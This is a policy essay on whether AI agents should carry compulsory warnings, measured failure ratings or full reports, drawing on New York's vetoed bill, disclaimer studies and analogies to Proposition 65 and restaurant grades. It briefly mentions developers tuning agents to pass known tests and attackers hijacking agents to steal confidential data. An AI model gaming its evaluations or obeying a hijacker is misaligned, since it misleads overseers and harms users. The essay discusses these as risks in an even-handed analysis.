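Insurance may be the easiest part of the proposal to adopt, because victims would get their money before anyone settled these questions. If one payment in 10,000 went to the wrong account and the average loss was €900, insurance would cost about 9 cents per payment, plus the insurer's expenses and profit. If one in 100 did, it would cost €9 plus the same additions. An insurer would need to know how often that agent fails at that job to set a price, which would give the developer or deployer a reason to measure it.

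## Should warnings about agents be compulsory?

Shoppers choosing between two grocery agents usually have no legal right to know how often each one fails. They also lack the leverage of an insurer, which can refuse to quote a price until it learns the failure rate. Proposals for compulsory warnings would give users some of this information, but they differ widely in how much.

### From a headline to a vetoed bill

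Computerworld's *The Next AI Wave* (January 22, 2025) says in its headline that agents "should come with warning labels". An interviewee told Computerworld that people used to give AI one task at a time, but now give an agent a whole job and let it work out the tasks. The headline does not specify what a label would contain or who would have to attach it.

The Washington Examiner opinion article *AI needs a warning label before it's too late* calls for a notice like the "black box" warning that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires on some medicines. Every AI product would carry clear warnings about confident falsehoods, scams, deepfakes and the danger of helping with harmful requests. Congress would set a single national standard, and technology executives could be taken to court if they released unsafe systems.

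The comparison with medicines is weaker than it looks. A boxed warning describes a particular danger of a particular drug or class of drugs, and it appears mainly in information written for doctors. A standard warning on every AI product would be much less specific. Boxed warnings can also do harm. In 2004 the FDA ordered one about suicidal thoughts in young people taking antidepressants. A 2024 review by Soumerai and colleagues found that after the warning, treatment for depression fell and suicides among young people rose. Other researchers dispute that the warning caused the rise.

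New York came close to making a warning compulsory. Campbell (2026) reports in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* that state lawmakers Clyde Vanel and Kristen Gonzalez acted after Meta's AI invented sexual harassment allegations against them and several colleagues in 2024. The state Senate passed an early version of the bill that year, but the Assembly adjourned without passing it, according to Byte Back's *Analyzing New York's Generative AI Warnings Bill*.

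The later bill, New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A3411B* (2025), covers AI models that generate "derived synthetic content", including text, images and audio. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke summarizes the final terms in *New York Legislature Passes GenAI Warning Bill* (2026). Anyone who owned, licensed or operated such a system would have had to "clearly and conspicuously display a notice" that its outputs "may be inaccurate". The fine was $1,000 for each user who did not get the notice, so a small firm that failed to notify 5,000 users could have owed $5 million. Lawmakers had already cut the fine from $25,000 and removed a requirement to "consistently apprise" users of the risk.

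The legislature passed the bill on March 9, 2026, and Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it on November 20. She objected that it covered every generative AI system regardless of context, including artistic work that nobody expects to be factual, and that it might violate free-speech protections. Vanel hopes to reach a compromise with her office next year. Hochul does not oppose all regulation of AI products, and four days after the veto she signed a five-year ban on toys powered by AI chatbots (Willard and Campbell, 2026, *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself*).

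The New York bill would have done little for people who use agents. Its "may be inaccurate" warning covers wrong answers, but not the risk that an agent may buy eggs a shopper didn't ask for. ChatGPT already displays a similar notice.

### A notice, a rating or a full report

A law could require three quite different kinds of disclosure. The examples here are for Larder, the invented grocery agent.

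| Disclosure | Example | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Generic warning | "Larder can make mistakes." | Remember that errors are possible |
| Measured rating | "Wrong in 17 of 1,000 standard test orders" | Compare Larder with a rival that took the same test |
| Full public report | Test orders, methods, every severe failure and the version tested | Check the rating and look for dangers it hides |

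New York's bill and the Washington Examiner's proposal both call for generic warnings, though the Examiner's would list more dangers. The case for compulsory disclosure depends mostly on the other two kinds.

### The case for compulsion

A developer can test its agent thousands of times, but a buyer sees only an advertisement and perhaps a short trial. Suppose one grocery agent gets 1% of orders wrong and another gets 5% wrong, and each wrong order costs the shopper $30. Errors then cost shoppers an average of $0.30 per order with the first agent and $1.50 with the second. If the first developer spends an extra $0.50 per order on checks, that is worthwhile because it saves shoppers $1.20. But if both products carry the same notice, shoppers have no reason to pay more for the safer one, and its developer can't recover the $0.50. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970,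 using the example of second-hand cars.

A sceptic can answer that the careful developer should publish its 1% voluntarily. The next-best developer would then publish too, and buyers would assume the worst of any developer that didn't. This works only if buyers can trust and compare the figures and notice when one is missing. It has not happened with agents so far. In the AI Agent Index, 25 of the 30 agents had no published results from the developer's own safety tests.

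Voluntary warnings are just as uneven. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of 41 models, collected 35,055 answers to questions about mental health. Only 11% included a disclaimer that the model was not qualified to give medical advice. Qwen 3.5 Plus gave one in 91% of its answers, while 21 models did so in fewer than 2%. The models were more consistent in recommending that users see a professional, which is a more useful caution and appeared in 85% of all answers.

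Some warnings appear where few people will see them. Campbell found that the chatbot Grok had a warning in its terms of service but not on the screen where users type. A university chatbot described in *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025) showed its warning only on the login page. Joshi found that some developers of "beta" agents gave little detail about their defences against prompt injection and relied on a warning to users.

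Comparable figures would help reliable products only if buyers acted on them. Indirect evidence suggests they would. Anthis, Cha and colleagues gave 577 people an AI diagram-drawing tool set to fail 10%, 30% or 50% of the time (*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, 2026). People used the tool less when they saw more errors. But they had experienced those errors themselves, and a printed percentage may affect people less.

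Requiring companies to publish failure rates could also help people who sue over harm from an agent, because a published rate would be good evidence that the company could have foreseen the harm. But if the law covered only tests that a company had chosen to run, the safest legal strategy would be to run none, so the law would have to require testing as well as publication.

### Objections and replies

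The most common objection is that people ignore warnings. CCIA (2026), a letter from a technology trade association asking Hochul for a veto, compares AI notices to cookie banners and to the hospital alarms that nurses stop noticing. Anthropic's testers blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, which gives the objection some support. However, the letter was partly about the "consistently apprise" wording, which lawmakers had already removed. A law could also require the warning only when a user gives an agent a new kind of job or permission. A measured rating could work even if most users ignored it, as long as journalists and business buyers took notice of it.

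Another worry is that companies will use a compulsory label to shift blame to the user. Anthropic already tells people that they are responsible for what its browser agent does. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin say in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) that disclosure seems to offer a company only limited protection. They cite the Air Canada chatbot ruling, but that case concerned advice, and a court might treat an agent's actions differently. Lawmakers could settle the matter by stating in the law that a label is no defence.

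Figures also go out of date, and developers can tune an agent to do well on a known test. The safeguards on Anthropic's browser agent, for example, did far worse on a harder test. The best response is for an outside body to test agents on tasks developers have not seen, and for each rating to expire when the model, tools or permissions change. This would limit gaming but not end it. It would also require frequent retesting, which strengthens the next objection.

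Small developers would pay more per order for the same test. Ruling out a failure rate of 0.1% takes 2,995 test orders without a failure. If a checker earning $40 an hour spends three minutes on each, the test costs about $6,000. That is less than one cent per order for a company that handles a million orders, but 60 cents for one that handles 10,000. The law could let the smaller company run 299 tests, at about 6 cents per order, and publish the weaker claim that its failure rate is probably below 1%. Exempting small companies altogether would be simpler, but their customers lose just as much from a wrong payment.

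Developers may also use a label as a substitute for fixing the product. If a developer can comply by admitting that its agent sometimes pays strangers, it may do that instead of adding a spending limit because it is cheaper. Defenders of labels reply that an embarrassing figure gives the developer a reason to improve, but a generic warning gives no such reason because it stays the same however good the product becomes. For the most serious dangers, a government can restrict the product instead, as New York did with toys.

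Finally, American companies object to the government telling them what to say. CCIA argues that courts allow compulsory warnings only when the science is beyond dispute, as with cigarettes. NetChoice, another trade association, says the New York bill defined AI so broadly that the label would apply to a huge range of businesses. US courts often apply a looser test to commercial disclosures, asking whether the required statement is factual and uncontroversial. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke notes that a federal court upheld a New York law requiring sellers to disclose when an algorithm used personal data to set a price, though that ruling is on appeal. A rule limited to agents that make payments, send messages or delete files would also avoid Hochul's concern about art. But companies could still challenge a rating if experts disagreed about what its test measured.

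### What AI disclaimers do to users

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the familiar warning on 186 medical students. The students read three ambiguous cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing a diagnosis for a case, they read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that supported the other one. Some students also saw a prominent warning: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

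This result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The confidence interval is so wide that the warning could have halved the odds of changing a diagnosis or doubled them. The students also rarely followed ChatGPT, so a warning could not have made them much more cautious. Because both diagnoses were plausible, the trial could measure whether students took advice but not whether they noticed errors.

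Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested whether people could tell good advice from bad. They asked 400 people to answer logic questions from a law school entrance exam and to estimate the number of beans in a jar. Each person answered alone, saw advice from a language model, then answered again. Some of the advice was wrong. One group saw the advice with a disclaimer encouraging them to check it.

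All the interventions in this experiment tended to make people rely less on the model, even when it was right. Only the disclaimer helped people both follow good advice and reject bad advice, and only on the logic questions.

*Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI* (Zhu, Chang and Kuik, 2025) compared the standard ChatGPT warning with a tailored one that described the specific problem in each answer. On history questions where the AI's answer contained a subtle error, people answered correctly 64% of the time with no warning, 81% with the standard warning and 89% with the tailored one. The pilot had only 18 participants, split among three groups, so these gaps are very uncertain. Oddly, all three groups did worse on errors the researchers considered obvious. A tailored warning requires software that has already found the error, and one participant asked why the system didn't just give the right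 answer.

A disclaimer may even increase trust. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), an exploratory survey of 52 people, found that some took an AI disclaimer as a sign of honesty. Moving the disclaimer or printing it in bold made no significant difference to how much people said it influenced them. But that measure is doubtful, because people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5 on average.

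| Experiment | People | Effect on trust | Effect on spotting errors | Effect on use of AI's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kıyak and colleagues | 186 | Not reported | Not measured | None found |
| Bo and colleagues | 400 | Confidence fitted results better on one task of two | Better on one task of two | Less reliance on wrong advice |
| Zhu and colleagues | 18 | Highest with tailored warnings | Better, most of all with tailored warnings | Not measured |
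| Todkar | 52 | No clear reduction | Not measured | Not measured |

Blanchard and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of how people use AI output, including the first two in the table, and concluded that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. For example, *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025), which they discuss, found that a message designed to lower trust in AI made people more sceptical of it in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims.

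Telling people where a system tends to fail looks more promising. In a 2023 experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, such descriptions helped people find errors in three kinds of task. Larder's invented test illustrates why this should work. Of its 2,000 orders, 100 listed an allergy, and one of those was dangerous. A warning that persuaded customers with allergies to shop for themselves would have removed all 100 orders, including the dangerous one. A general warning that led people to cancel 100 orders at random would have had only a one-in-20 chance of stopping it.

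### Proposition 65

A California law, Proposition 65, has required warnings about chemicals since the 1980s. A business with ten or more employees must warn people before knowingly exposing them to any of about 900 chemicals the state lists as causing cancer or reproductive harm. For cancer, the threshold for a warning is roughly one extra case among 100,000 people exposed daily for a lifetime.

California's Proposition 65 makes it cheaper for a company to warn than to find out whether a warning is necessary. A company that doesn't warn has to prove that exposure is below the threshold, and risks a penalty of up to $2,500 a day for each violation. Private citizens can sue and keep a quarter of the penalty. An unnecessary sign costs almost nothing, so businesses have put them up in hotels, car parks and coffee shops. In 2018 a judge ruled against coffee sellers that had not warned customers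 about acrylamide, a chemical that forms when beans are roasted. The state exempted coffee the next year. Because the signs look similar whether a hazard is serious or trivial, shoppers can't tell which kind they are being warned about.

Proposition 65 has still changed what companies sell. When researchers from the Silent Spring Institute and the University of California, Berkeley interviewed 32 manufacturers and retailers, about three-quarters said the law had led them to reformulate products. Some replacements may be no safer. Knox and colleagues (2024) found that after California listed the plastics chemical BPA, levels of BPA in Americans' bodies fell by about 15%, while levels of BPS, a close substitute that the state had not listed, rose by about 20%. Other pressures on BPA could explain part of this change.

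Companies can avoid a Proposition 65 warning by removing the chemical, and this incentive produced the California law's main benefit. New York's bill would have required a notice that AI "may be inaccurate" however much a developer improved its product, so it would have reproduced California's excess of warnings without that incentive.

### Restaurant grades and trans fat labels

In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade by the entrance. Inspectors gave an A to restaurants that scored 90 or more out of 100. Jin and Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers paid more attention to hygiene and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%. The grades became a standard example of disclosure that makes sellers improve.

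Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) challenged the most important of these findings. Using more data, they traced the apparent fall in illness to a salmonella outbreak that had struck southern California before the grades began. Cases there would have fallen anyway as the outbreak ended. They found no reliable sign that the grades made people healthier.

Scores can also rise without kitchens getting cleaner. After grading began, an unusually large number of restaurants scored just above 90, which suggests that some inspectors rounded up. In San Diego, which used a similar system, nearly every restaurant got an A. If agents were rated against a pass mark, testers would face the same pressure to round up, especially if developers could choose and pay them.

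Labels for trans fat, an industrial fat linked to heart disease, offer stronger evidence. From 2006, US food companies had to print the amount on packaged food, and many changed their recipes. Shangguan and colleagues (2019), who combined studies from several countries, estimated that labelling cut the trans fat content of products by about 64%. Labelling was probably not the only cause, because cities were also starting to ban trans fat in restaurants, and lawsuits and bad publicity gave companies other reasons to remove it.

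The US label also had a loophole that let a company print "0 g" if a serving contained less than half a gram of trans fat. Someone who ate four servings with 0.4 g each would consume 1.6 g from a product labelled "0 g". In 2015 the FDA decided to remove the main source of artificial trans fat from the food supply. The label had not prevented this stricter rule, which was easier to adopt because so many companies had already changed their recipes.

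### How far this carries over to agents

None of the disclaimer experiments involved an agent that took actions. Participants read something an AI had written and then decided what to do, so a warning could still help. Someone who uses an agent may learn of a mistake only after losing money. To be useful, a warning has to appear when the user hands over a job or grants a permission. Generic warnings will probably do even less for agents than for chatbots, because users see less of the work.

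The consequences of too much trust can also be worse. Mitchell and colleagues describe an attacker who hijacks an agent to steal confidential information, then uses that information to damage the victim's finances and find further targets. Those later victims would not have seen a warning shown to the agent's user.

Ratings may suit some agents better than chatbots, because a grocery order is either right or wrong, while experts can disagree about whether a chatbot's summary is accurate. Restaurant inspectors can use one checklist because all restaurants prepare food, and a tester could do the same for agents that do one job, such as ordering groceries or issuing refunds. A general-purpose agent has no single failure rate, so it would need a separate rating for each common job.

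Evidence about how sellers respond to labels should carry over to agents better than evidence about how readers respond, because it doesn't depend on whether users read the label. A developer can't simply remove unreliability the way a food company can remove an ingredient, but it can remove a permission. If a label had to list everything an agent can do without approval, a developer might stop the agent from making unapproved purchases so that it no longer had to list them.

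| Audience | Disclosure the evidence favours | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Users about to hand over a job | A short warning about the cases where the agent fails and what it can do alone | Promising with other AI tools, untested with agents |
| Businesses, reviewers and other buyers | A measured rating from an outside tester | Indirect: disclosure changed products in other industries |
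| Regulators, insurers and researchers | A full report | No experiments, but nobody can check a rating without one |
| People who never chose the agent | A notice that an AI acted, and a person to contact | Untested |

The evidence does not support compulsory generic warnings on every AI product. They cost little but are unlikely to change much for users or developers. There is a reasonable case for compulsory ratings and reports for agents that do one well-defined job and take actions that are hard to undo, such as making payments. Because the benefits are uncertain, a government should start with one kind of agent and measure whether wrong payments fall. It should count them from bank or customer records, because the restaurant grades showed that scores can rise without any clear improvement in health.
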